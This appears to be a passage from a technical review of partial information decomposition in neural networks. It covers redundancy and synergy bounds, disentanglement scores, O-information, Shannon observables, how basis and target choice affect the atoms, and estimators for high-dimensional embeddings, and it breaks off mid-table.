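Under every non-negative measure, synergy must be present if C is negative, and redundancy must be present if C is positive. The bounds can never show that both are present, and they can show unique information only for the source that provides more information by itself.

A range that includes zero is inconclusive. In the example from Halder and colleagues, one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy, and the bounds allow anything from 0 to 1 bit of each.

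The guarantee also fails if atoms can be negative. For exclusive-or, the bounds require exactly 1 bit of synergy, but the shared exclusions measure gives 0.415 bits.

### Disentanglement in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses an image into a few random numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the image from them. Its representation is disentangled if a separate latent variable captures each underlying factor of the images, such as an object's size or position. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) used the two-source bounds to test for disentanglement.

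The target is one factor, X1 is one latent variable, and X2 is all the other latent variables. Information about the factor is disentangled if it is unique to X1 (U1), redundant if the other variables repeat it, and synergistic if it can be read only by combining X1 with them. For each factor, the UniBound score takes the largest lower bound on U1 over all choices of X1 and divides it by the factor's entropy, then averages the results over the factors.

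An older score, the mutual information gap, compares the most informative latent variable with only the second most informative one, so it can miss a copy of that information spread across several variables. Tokui and Sato demonstrated this by adding latent variables that mixed all the original ones. In an exactly solvable case with five factors, UniBound fell to zero as the noise in the added variables became negligible, while the mutual information gap kept about 90% of its original value.

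They then trained four kinds of VAE, each with six latent variables, on two sets of synthetic images. The latent variables contain noise with a known distribution, so the mutual informations are finite and can be computed by sampling. The results for one of the sets, dSprites, which has black-and-white images of simple shapes, were:

| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | JointVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
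| Shape | flat | redundant | flat | redundant |
| Scale | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |
| Orientation | synergistic | flat | synergistic | redundant |
| Horizontal position | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |
| Vertical position | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |

"Disentangled" is the strictest label because it requires the lowest possible unique information to exceed the highest possible redundancy and synergy. "Redundant" and "synergistic" require only that one atom's range is clearly higher than the other's, and "flat" means that no atom stands out. Tokui and Sato assigned the labels by looking at plots and ignored the error bars. They also kept only the best four of the eight training runs for each metric.

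FactorVAE scored higher than β-VAE on the mutual information gap for dSprites but had a low UniBound score. Its latent variables overlap little in pairs, but each one overlaps substantially with the rest as a group. FactorVAE uses an auxiliary network to detect and discourage dependence between latent variables, and Tokui and Sato suspect that this network detects dependence between pairs but misses it in larger groups.

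The JointVAE column is weaker evidence about the method itself. JointVAE's training pushes the latent variables to carry a preset amount of information, and Tokui and Sato found lower redundancy when they reduced that amount.

### O-information: a balance for many variables

O-information extends the balance between redundancy and synergy to any number of variables. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X1,…,Xn) + Σ [H(Xi) − H(all variables except Xi)]

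With three variables, Ω equals the co-information, so for a target and two sources it is R − S. Ω is n − 2 for n copies of a fair coin, and −(n − 2) for n coins that are random except that their parity is always even.

Unlike co-information, O-information distinguishes three sources that each copy the target from three sources whose parity is the target. When the target is counted as a fourth variable, O-information is +2 for the copies and −2 for the parity.

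For n variables, it requires only 2n + 1 entropies: the joint entropy, one for each variable, and one for each set that leaves out a single variable. A target and five sources need 13 entropies, whereas the full lattice has 7,579 atoms. This makes it practical for larger systems, and researchers have applied it to image classifiers.

Like co-information, O-information can be zero when redundancy and synergy are both present. It adds across independent subsystems, so an exclusive-or system (−1) and three copies of an independent coin flip (+1) total zero. O-information also does not treat any variable as the target. Three neurons that copy one another but provide no information about the label still give +1 when the label is included as a fourth variable, so a positive value for a layer and its label is not evidence of redundant information about the label.

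### Shannon observables: averages over the lattice

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) keeps the target and defines two quantities. The average degree of redundancy, r, is how many single sources can provide a typical bit of information about the target. The average degree of vulnerability, v, is how many sources are indispensable for such a bit. An earlier version of the paper called such quantities Shannon invariants.

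Each atom's label determines its degree of redundancy and its degree of vulnerability. The atom {1}{23} is available from source 1 alone, so its degree of redundancy is 1. Its degree of vulnerability is 0, because losing source 1 leaves sources 2 and 3, and losing source 2 or 3 leaves source 1. The atom {12} has a degree of redundancy of 0, because no single source provides it, and a degree of vulnerability of 2, because it needs both source 1 and source 2.

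I(T;Xi) is the sum of all atoms available from source i alone. Adding these informations over all sources therefore counts each atom once for every single source that can provide it. Dividing by the joint information gives the average:

r = Σ I(T;Xi) / I(T;X1,…,Xn)

Similarly, the information that source i adds to all the others is the sum of the atoms for which it is indispensable:

v = Σ I(T;Xi | all other sources) / I(T;X1,…,Xn)

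Both formulas use only the rule that atoms add up to mutual informations, so they hold for every redundancy measure that satisfies it. Computing both requires 2n + 1 mutual informations.

| Target | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| Bit that three sources copy | 3 | 0 |
| Parity of three sources | 0 | 3 |
| Copy of one source, with two irrelevant sources | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two sources, plus a bit that two others copy | 1 | 1 |

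In the last row, an example from the paper, half the information is purely synergistic and half is purely redundant, but the averages are the same as for a single useful source.

Information can also be both synergistic and robust. If any two of three sources together reveal a bit but no single source does, both averages are zero. The two averages therefore distinguish ideas that coincide when there are only two sources.

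If atoms are non-negative, the averages also give bounds. At least a fraction 1 − r of the information is not available from any single source, and at least 1 − v remains available whichever single source is removed. When r is above 1, at least (r − 1)/(n − 1) of the information is available from two or more single sources. This last bound weakens quickly as layers get wider. With five neurons, r = 3 gives a bound of one half, but with 2,048 neurons even r = 100 gives only about 5%.

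### An image classifier and a face autoencoder

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits, taking the digit as the target and the neurons of a layer as sources. They randomly rounded each activation to one of the two nearest of eight fixed levels, which keeps the information finite. They treated the training images as the whole population, so the results describe how the networks encode those images.

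Three hidden layers had five neurons each. In every run, r was higher in the second and third of these layers than in the first by the end of training. Vulnerability, v, fell during training in every layer and every run. Ehrlich and colleagues had already found that the label becomes readable from fewer neurons at once, but their measure cannot distinguish information held by one neuron from information repeated across many. The rise in r and fall in v point to repetition.

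The researchers also tested whether vulnerability predicts how much accuracy a network loses when a neuron is removed. Each neuron's term in v is the share of the layer's label information that is lost without that neuron. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on test images. The rank correlation between a neuron's term and the loss of accuracy was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers. None of five common measures of importance, including the size of a neuron's weights, correlated significantly with the loss in all three.

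In other networks, they silenced a random neuron in one layer at every training step, a form of dropout. This cut the layer's vulnerability by roughly a factor of 100 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing a neuron from such a layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks. Together with the correlations, this is strong evidence that v measures something that matters in these networks, although layers of five neurons are far smaller than those in modern models.

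The second network was a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs face images without the random latent variables of a VAE. The target was the input image, and the largest layers had 2,048 sources. With a bottleneck of 128 neurons, the layers after the bottleneck had higher r than layers of the same size before it, and v was about zero everywhere. Among bottlenecks of 12 to 20 neurons, the wider ones had higher r and lower v.

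The near-zero vulnerability is unsurprising because identifying one of 100,000 equally likely training images takes only 16.6 bits, which a wide layer can easily provide with one neuron missing. If the layers before and after the bottleneck both identify the image, the higher r after it means only that individual neurons there carry more information about which image it was, not that they repeat the same visual features.

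### Errors in the mutual informations

None of these quantities is more reliable than the mutual information or entropy estimates used to compute it. Suppose two sources carry no information about the target, separately or together, but estimates from a finite sample are 0.02 bits for each source and 0.1 bits for the pair. Then C = −0.06, and the bounds imply at least 0.06 bits of synergy when the true synergy is zero.

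Estimation error is harder to avoid in larger systems. Vulnerability depends on small differences between the information in all the sources and in all but one. O-information multiplies the joint entropy by n − 2, so its accuracy depends on errors in the other entropies cancelling most of the error in that term. The number of calculations grows only linearly with the number of variables, but many of them involve nearly the whole system, and these are the hardest quantities to estimate.

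## How the choice of sources and target fixes what an atom is about

PID can be applied to any three variables, so a researcher must choose which parts of a network to treat as sources and what to use as the target. Two reasonable choices can give opposite atoms for the same network, even when every non-negative redundancy measure agrees on the atoms for each choice.

### What each pair of sources and target asks

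| Sources | Target | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one layer | True label | How do the neurons share the information that the task needs? |
| Two layers | True label | What label information does the network lose between them? |
| One latent variable and all the others | Factor behind the image | Does one variable hold the factor by itself? |
| Image and text embeddings | Model's answer | Which input does the answer vary with? |
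| Activity of two attention heads | Their activity some tokens later | How well does the pair predict its own future? |
| Two kinds of input to a neuron | The neuron's output | How does the neuron combine its inputs? |

The true label and the model's answer are easy to confuse as targets because they agree whenever the model is right. Suppose a picture shows a red or a green object with equal probability, and an independent coin toss chooses between two wordings of the question "What colour is it?" A badly trained model answers "red" to one wording and "green" to the other, whatever the picture shows. With the true label as the target, the image embedding has 1 bit of unique information and the text embedding has none. With the model's answer as the target, the text embedding has 1 bit of unique information and the image embedding has none. The atoms for the true label describe what someone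 could learn about the colour from the embeddings, while those for the model's answer describe what that answer depends on.

When the target is a later activation, the atoms are no longer defined in terms of the task. Riedl and Rosas describe tests in which the sources are the present states of two components and the target is their joint state a few steps later. Synergy in such a test helps predict that later state, but it need not be information about the correct answer.

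*A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) takes a neuron's output as the target. One source is the data the neuron processes, and the other is context, such as a label or feedback from other neurons. High redundancy means the neuron outputs information present in both sources. High unique information from the data means it passes on information in the data that the context lacks. These atoms describe a processing step more directly than atoms whose target is a label, because the neuron computes its output from the sources.

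Swapping a source with the target also changes the atoms. In the AND gate, MMI gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy about the output T. If X1 is the target instead, and X2 and T are the sources, X2 alone provides no information about X1, T alone provides 0.311 bits, and the two together provide 0.5. Under any non-negative measure, redundancy is therefore zero, T has 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.189 bits. Co-information is −0.189 bits in both cases because it is symmetric in all three variables.

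*Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) compares different assignments of variables as sources and target, and splits redundancy into a part that comes from correlation between the sources and a part that does not. None of the AND gate's redundancy can come from correlation between its inputs, because they are independent. Redundancy between two neurons is therefore not evidence that their activations are correlated.

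The atoms also depend on how finely the target divides the inputs. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two embeddings functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the target once the other is known. In a non-negative PID, this means that all the information they carry about the target is redundant. They prove that similarity for a fine target implies similarity for any coarser target computed from it, but that the converse does not hold. For example, two layers that are wholly redundant about an animal's breed are also wholly redundant about whether it is a cat or a dog. The most demanding target is the input itself.

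### Layers, groups and neurons left out

When each layer of a network computes its activations only from the layer before, a later layer X2 is a function of any earlier layer X1. X2 then adds no information about the target T once X1 is known, so I(T;X2|X1) = U2 + S = 0. If atoms can't be negative, choosing these two layers as sources makes both U2 and S zero for every target. Redundancy is then all the information X2 has about T, and U1 is the information about T lost between the two layers. Any reported synergy must come from estimation error or from a change the researcher made to the activations. In a transformer, this argument requires X1 to include the embeddings of all tokens, because the later embedding of one token also depends on the others.

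With single neurons as sources, the neurons that a study leaves out can matter as much as those it includes. In the earlier system, T is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, and X3 is a copy of T. Someone who samples only X1 and X2 finds 1 bit of pure synergy and may conclude that the label is hard to read from this layer, although X3 alone determines it. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that sampling can also cause the opposite error, because it misses synergy among more neurons than the sample contains. They conclude that a sample puts no bound on how many neurons an observer needs.

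Merging neurons into groups is safer when measuring how many neurons an observer needs on average. If each group contains d neurons and an observer needs C groups on average, it needs between C and dC single neurons on average. A result of 1.2 pairs therefore means between 1.2 and 2.4 neurons. But grouping hides synergy within a group. For example, if X1 and X2 form one source and X3 the other, the same bit of information is entirely redundant between the two sources.

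### Rotating the coordinates

The numbers in an embedding are coordinates, and another set of axes would describe the same vector equally well. Suppose an embedding consists of two independent Gaussian variables Z1 and Z2, each with variance 1, and let T = Z1 + N, where N is independent noise of variance 1. Z1 provides 0.5 bits about T and Z2 provides none, so all 0.5 bits are unique to Z1 under any non-negative measure.

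Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

Y1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

Y2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

Y1 and Y2 are again independent with variance 1, and together they still provide 0.5 bits. T has variance 2, and knowing Y1 reduces this to 1.5, so Y1 provides ½ log2(2/1.5) = 0.21 bits. Y2 provides the same. MMI now gives R = 0.21, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.29. Smaller angles give values in between:

| Rotation | R | U1 | U2 | S |
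|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 30° | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 45° | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Changing the redundancy measure does not solve this problem. Co-information falls from 0 to −0.085 bits under the 45-degree rotation, so every non-negative measure must give at least 0.085 bits of synergy that was absent before. Two averages that do not depend on the choice of measure also change. The average degree of redundancy falls from 1 to 0.83, and the average degree of vulnerability rises from 1 to 1.17.

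Rotating an embedding's axes can change the atoms if the rotation mixes coordinates from different sources. Rotating the axes within a single source vector leaves every mutual information unchanged, and therefore the MMI and BROJA atoms too. So atoms between an image embedding and a text embedding do not depend on the axes of either one, whereas atoms between two subspaces of one embedding depend on how the researcher split it.

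This dependence is appropriate when the question is about particular coordinates. For example, a rotation that spreads a factor over several latent variables should lower Tokui and Sato's disentanglement score.

### When a basis is privileged

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network treats differently from other axes. The neurons of a hidden layer usually form one, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces each neuron's negative values with zero, so rotating the inputs, applying ReLU and rotating back generally gives a different result from applying ReLU alone.

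The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, has no such step between layers. According to the forum post *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*, rotating the stream and the weights together should therefore leave the model's function unchanged. Yet *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, Anthropic, 2023) found that trained models do have special coordinates there. It tentatively attributes them to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each parameter, and reports that tests ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

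A later forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, gives a reason to suspect that Adam causes a privileged basis. Rotating a network's parameter space before training and undoing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the resulting model under plain gradient descent, but it does under Adam.

This evidence gives reason to treat the coordinates of a residual stream as not entirely arbitrary, but it doesn't show that each one is a meaningful unit, because a few coordinates with unusual statistics are enough to make a basis privileged. Repeating the decomposition after random rotations is a useful check on claims about individual coordinates. If the atoms barely change, the result is about the embedding as a whole rather than its individual coordinates.

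### Deterministic networks make everything redundant

Even a well-chosen set of variables can give atoms that don't reflect what a network has learned. If two exact embeddings each identify the input, they are wholly redundant about any label T that the input determines. The redundancy measures I_min, MMI, BROJA and shared exclusions all give R = H(T) and set the other atoms to zero.

Single neurons have the same problem. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that if activation functions are invertible, initial weights are random and precision is unlimited, two different inputs give a neuron different activations with probability one. Each neuron's activation therefore identifies every image in a finite dataset, so all the neurons' information about the label is redundant. No later layer can use this information, because it is in digits that are far too fine.

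Image and text embeddings come from different inputs, so they need not be fully redundant. But if the encoders give each distinct image and each distinct question its own embedding, the embeddings have the same mutual information with the target as the raw files. When the target is the true label, the decomposition is then the same for every such model, so it describes the dataset. If each image and each question also occurs only once in the dataset, either one identifies the other, and all their information about the label is redundant.

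For continuous targets, the mutual information itself can be infinite. In the rotation example, let the noise in T have standard deviation σ instead of 1. As σ shrinks, T approaches an exact function of the embedding:

| σ | Joint information | R between rotated coordinates (MMI) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.49 | 2.84 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.50 | 6.14 |

As σ approaches 0, redundancy approaches 0.5 bits, but synergy grows without limit. At σ = 0, the joint information and the synergy are both infinite, although T is only a weighted sum of the two coordinates. A finite estimate from exact activations therefore depends on the precision or noise that the estimator assumes.

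The activation function can affect whether information about the input is finite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states that this information is infinite or constant for tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. With ordinary ReLU, which can merge inputs, the information may be finite but isn't guaranteed to be. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that it can be finite in a deterministic ReLU network even when the input is continuous.

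### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers discovered how serious this problem was while debating how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that during training, a hidden layer gains information about its input and then loses some of it. They suggested that this second phase, called compression, explains why deep networks perform well on new data. They trained a small tanh network to classify 4,096 equally likely input patterns and estimated the information by sorting activations into bins.

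Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the result with 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared. They traced the compression to saturation. As the weights grow, most tanh activations move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, which leaves about 1 bit per neuron. Making the bins narrower near −1 and 1 removed the compression from most layers of the same tanh network. At full machine precision, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs, for nearly all of training.

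Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, agreed that the true information could not have fallen and argued that the binned figures had measured clustering instead. During training, inputs of the same class move closer together in a layer, so more of them land in the same bin. They also built networks with real noise, where the information is well defined, and found that it sometimes did fall during training, with changes that followed the clustering. Both papers give reason to doubt that compression causes good performance on new data.

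Atoms computed from binned activations have this ambiguity too. They can fairly describe how activations cluster at a stated resolution, but a trend in them may reflect saturation or growing weights.

### Noise or rounding inside the network

Noise makes the information finite, but the estimate depends on where the noise enters. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose output is w2·w1·X. Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 leaves every output the same. But if the input has variance 1 and a researcher adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden activation only for the analysis, the activation's information about the input rises from 0.5 bits at w1 = 1 to 3.33 bits at w1 = 10, even though the two networks behave identically in use.

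Noise added only for analysis can also create synergy between successive layers. Suppose both layers contain an exact copy of a target with variance 1, and the researcher adds independent noise of variance 1 to each. MMI then gives 0.29 bits of synergy. The second noisy layer is no longer a function of the first, so the rule that successive layers have no synergy doesn't apply.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron while the network trains and runs. Later layers receive the noisy values, so they cannot contain more information than earlier ones. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. The resulting atoms would describe the noisy network, so applying them to an ordinary one requires evidence that the two have similar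 embeddings.

The other way to limit precision is to train the network with only a few activation levels. *Information Bottleneck* distinguishes this from binning the activations afterwards, because only a network trained this way computes with the rounded values. Ehrlich and colleagues used eight levels per neuron and reached 95.1% accuracy on new handwritten digits. With eight levels, one neuron can carry at most 3 bits, less than the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely digits.

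Rounding helps less as layers get wider. Five neurons rounded to 3 bits each can hold 15 bits, slightly less than the 15.9 bits needed to tell 60,000 training images apart, but six can hold 18. A wide layer can easily have a different rounded activation pattern for every image, and two layers that do are again wholly redundant.

### Information usable by a limited decoder

Another remedy limits what the observer can compute and leaves the network unchanged. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message can provide full information about its contents, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code, but a realistic observer learns almost nothing from it.

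Their definition starts with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](t) to every target value t after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(T|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log2 f[X](T)

Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with the best prediction made without X:

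I_V(X→T) = H_V(T|no input) − H_V(T|X)

If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the data can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. For example, a logistic regression that receives two independent fair bits can do no better than guess their exclusive-or, so the bits provide no usable information about it. A neuron in a later layer that computes the exclusive-or provides 1 usable bit.

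Usable information can replace mutual information in the PID equations. The two-source bounds still hold as long as every predictor available for one source is also available for the pair, because adding a second source then cannot make the best prediction worse. The resulting atoms can distinguish trained from untrained layers even when both layers uniquely determine the input.

But the atoms now depend on the decoder as well as the network. With logistic regression as the decoder, exclusive-or has no synergy, while a small neural network recovers the usual 1 bit. Almudévar and Ortega similarly note that two embeddings that differ for a weak decoder may be equivalent for a stronger one. As the decoder becomes more powerful, the atoms approach the trivial result that everything is redundant. The atoms also still depend on the basis when the decoder is limited. In the rotation example, a linear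 regression on Z1 explains a variance of 1 in T, but a regression on either rotated coordinate explains only 0.5.

I think usable information is the best of these remedies for measuring what a later layer could extract from an embedding, provided the decoder resembles that layer. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for simple families of decoders, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. No estimator of mutual information has this guarantee in general.

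### Norms and averages

Many studies replace each embedding with a single number before decomposing it. Riedl and Rosas describe how Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each attention head's output vector at each token to its L2 norm, or length. The norm stays the same when the basis is rotated, which removes one source of arbitrariness, but it discards the vector's direction. If a head outputs some vector for cats and the opposite vector for dogs, its output carries 1 bit about the label, but the norm carries none.

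Replacing vectors with their norms can never increase mutual information, but it can increase synergy. Let T and K be independent fair bits. The first head's output has length 2 if T and K differ and length 1 if they agree, and it points in one of two directions depending on K. The second head's output has length 2 if K is 1 and length 1 otherwise. The first head's full vector determines T by itself, so all the information about T is unique to that head. Neither norm alone gives any information about T, but the two together determine it, so using norms raises the synergy from 0 to 1 bit.

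Averaging over tokens loses their order and dilutes information that only a few of them carry. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and one embedding coordinate has an independent Gaussian value of variance 1 at each token. The target is the coordinate's value at one particular token plus noise of variance 1. That token provides 0.5 bits about the target, but the average over all 100 provides only 0.004 bits. A decomposition of averaged embeddings would therefore miss almost all the information that the full sequence contains about the target.

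## How atoms are estimated from high-dimensional embeddings

The small systems considered so far had known probabilities. For a real network, researchers must estimate the atoms from a finite set of inputs, with the embeddings and target value for each. Counting how often each embedding occurs fails because an embedding of several hundred numbers almost never occurs twice. An estimator must therefore replace the embeddings with something simpler or assume a form for their distribution.

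| Method | Redundancy measure | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Binning or clustering, then counting | Any discrete measure | The categories keep the information about the target |
| Gaussian formulas | MMI, BROJA and some others | Linear relationships and Gaussian noise |
| Convex programme | BROJA | The same as binning or clustering |
| BATCH | BROJA | Well-trained networks and representative batches |
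| Normalising flows | BROJA | Invertible maps that make the data Gaussian |
| Nearest neighbours | Shared exclusions | Enough samples close to one another |

### Binning, principal components and clusters

Binning divides the range of each coordinate into intervals, either of equal width or with equal numbers of samples, and replaces each activation with the index of its interval. The researcher then counts how often each combination of source and target values occurs, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and applies a discrete redundancy measure.

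The resulting atoms describe the binned variables. Binning, like replacing vectors with their norms, can turn unique information into synergy. For example, the target might be whether X1 is odd or even. If each bin contains one odd and one even value, the binned X1 no longer determines the target on its own, but it may still do so together with another source.

The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates with three bins each have 59,049 combinations, more than many datasets have samples. Many studies therefore reduce the number of coordinates first, often with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the embeddings vary most. This works if those directions also carry the information about the target.

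They need not do so. Let L, M and K be independent variables that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be the pair (L, M). The two embeddings are

X1 = (10L, K)

X2 = (10L, KM)

Each embedding alone reveals L but provides no information about M. Multiplying their second coordinates gives M, so the two embeddings together provide 2 bits. MMI and BROJA both give 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

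The first coordinate of each embedding has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. PCA with one component keeps 99% of the variance but discards the second coordinate, which removes the synergy and leaves the redundancy. If the target were M alone, the shortened embeddings would provide no information about it. Scaling every coordinate to variance 1 first would not reliably help, because if 50 further coordinates copied L, the first component would again capture only L.

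Natural data can also carry useful information in low-variance directions. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) split the principal components of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into bands of ten. Bands across the whole range carried information about the class. The leading components mattered most, but classification also needed the low-variance ones. A decomposition between bands gave large redundant and synergistic atoms and very little unique information. These are components of images, so the result does not show how much information PCA discards from a trained network's embeddings.

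*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) used PCA when tracking a synergy-based quantity during the training of ResNets, a family of image classifiers. With 25 components the curves were erratic, and the apparent phases of compression became more pronounced as the number of components grew. The paper's synergy is not a PID atom, but its results are a good reason to repeat any PCA-based decomposition with different numbers of components.

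Clustering replaces each embedding with its cluster number, which then serves as the source. The common k-means method places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest centre. The source can then carry at most log2(k) bits, or 4.32 bits for 20 clusters. Clustering assumes that embeddings close together provide the same information about the target. In the example above, two clusters would form around the two values of 10L, and the synergy would again be lost.

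### A benchmark against exact atoms

Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, measured how compression affects atoms when the exact values can be calculated. Their sources are questionnaire answers, each with only a few possible values, rather than neural activations. One answer is the target, another is the first source, and the second source, E, is a compressed summary of the remaining answers.

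Of the 13 methods compared for making this summary, the most accurate was a supervised one that repeatedly merges similar groups of answer combinations. It chooses the merges so that E keeps as much as possible of the information that the remaining answers add about the target once the first source is known.

For the main test, Hourican and colleagues built 50 probability models from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and drew 600,000 samples from each. They used MMI to calculate the full lattice of atoms for three, four and five sources, then combined the atoms into four that could be compared with the compressed version. With five sources, the best method's errors added up to 0.048 bits on average, about 19% of the total information.

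Compression distorted synergy and the unique information of E the most. Eleven of the 13 methods reproduced redundancy and the unique information of the first source almost perfectly, but this is largely because of MMI. As long as the first source is the weaker one, its information determines both atoms, so compression cannot change them unless it makes E the weaker source. The near-perfect match is therefore weak evidence that compression would preserve redundancy under another measure.

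The average error in synergy was only 0.0095 bits with five sources, but the true synergy was also very small. The median relative error grew from about 21% with three sources to 76% with five. Estimated and exact synergy still had a correlation of 0.92, so the estimates were much more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring their synergy.

The benchmark also included four other redundancy measures. For the one that allows negative atoms, the best method's total error exceeded the information being decomposed. Hourican and colleagues explain that compression disrupts the cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Shared exclusions was not in the benchmark, but its atoms can also be negative, so it may have the same problem.

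Hourican and colleagues then applied the method to a 28-item empathy questionnaire, which is too large for an exact calculation. In this larger network, synergy averaged 23% of the information, compared with 6% to 9% in the PHQ-9 data, and it exceeded redundancy in 71% of the 133 pairs analysed. They attribute the difference to the design of the questionnaires, because the PHQ-9 measures a single kind of severity and the empathy questionnaire covers four facets.

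Sample size is another possible explanation. The empathy data have 1,973 respondents, compared with 24,292 and 154,291 in the two PHQ-9 datasets, and the paper warns that its synergy share depends on sample size. The share was about 8% for the full PHQ-9 data but 19% and 26% in two subgroups of 8,879 people, although the subgroup figures cover only the strongest connections. The empathy questionnaire's 23% share barely changed across compression methods, but they all used the same small sample, so they could share an error.

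The benchmark's 19% error may underestimate the error for a neural network, because reducing 768 activations to 20 clusters compresses the data much more than summarising four questionnaire answers in at most 12 groups.

### Gaussian estimators for BROJA

Gaussian methods keep every coordinate but describe the data only by means and covariances. For a vector target, the determinant of the covariance matrix takes the place of the variance:

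I(T;X) = ½ log2 [det Cov(T) / det Cov(T|X)]

Cov(T|X) is the covariance of the errors left by the best linear prediction of T from X. The three mutual informations, and so the MMI atoms, follow directly. BROJA is harder because it requires minimising over joint distributions.

Venkatesh and Schamberg's 2021 method avoids this minimisation by using deficiency. X1's deficiency measures, in bits, how far the best imitation of X1 made from X2 alone falls short of reproducing X1's relationship to the target. If a perfect imitation is possible, X1 has no unique information, as under BROJA. Subtracting each source's deficiency from its mutual information with the target gives two candidates for redundancy, and the method takes the smaller. To keep the calculation manageable, the method considers only linear imitations with added Gaussian noise, so the calculated deficiency may be too high.

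*Gaussian partial information decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) applies the BROJA minimisation to high-dimensional data but searches only jointly Gaussian distributions. This restricted search can miss the true minimum, in which case it overestimates unique information and underestimates redundancy and synergy.

Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues proved in *Partial information decomposition via normalizing flows in latent Gaussian distributions* (2025) that if each source is jointly Gaussian with the target, some jointly Gaussian distribution attains the true minimum. When the covariances are known, the 2023 method therefore gives the exact BROJA atoms for such data rather than a bound.

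Both methods still approached the minimum step by step. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replaced the search with a formula. Let Γ1 and Γ2 be the covariances of the target given X1 and given X2. The formula uses the values λ that solve

Γ2 v = λ Γ1 v

Each solution compares the sources along one direction of the target, and λ is the error variance left by X2 divided by the error variance left by X1. When λ is above 1, X1 predicts that direction better. The unique atoms are

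U1 = ½ Σ max(0, log2 λ)

U2 = ½ Σ max(0, −log2 λ)

For example, let the target consist of two independent features, each with variance 1. X1 reduces the variance of the first to 1/4 and of the second to 1/2, while X2 does the reverse. Each source provides 1.5 bits about the target. The values of λ are 2 and 1/2, so each source has 0.5 bits of unique information, and the remaining 1 bit is redundant. If the noise in the two sources is independent, the pair provides 2.32 bits, which leaves 0.32 bits of synergy. For the same data, MMI gives R = 1.5, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.82.

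The formula and the earlier solvers agreed to within 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on a standard test. The formula's main benefit is speed. An analysis of brain scans took 14.5 minutes with the formula and was projected to take 21 days with the solver of Zhao and colleagues.

### Blackwell redundancy

*Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) independently derives a closed form for BROJA synergy with two sources. It also handles any number of sources by solving a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is global. The only unknown is a *d* × *d* matrix, where *d* is the target's dimension, and the solver gives a provable bound on how far its answer is from the optimum.

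Kolchinsky's measure of redundancy, Blackwell redundancy, differs from BROJA's. It is the most information about T that a variable can carry if it can be generated separately from X1 and from X2, each time using only that source and independent noise.

The two definitions can disagree for a simple system. Let T1 and T2 be independent features of variance 1, let X1 be T1 plus noise, and let X2 be (T1 + T2)/√2 plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. Each source provides 0.5 bits about the pair (T1, T2).

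| Definition | R | U1 and U2 | S | Sum of all four |
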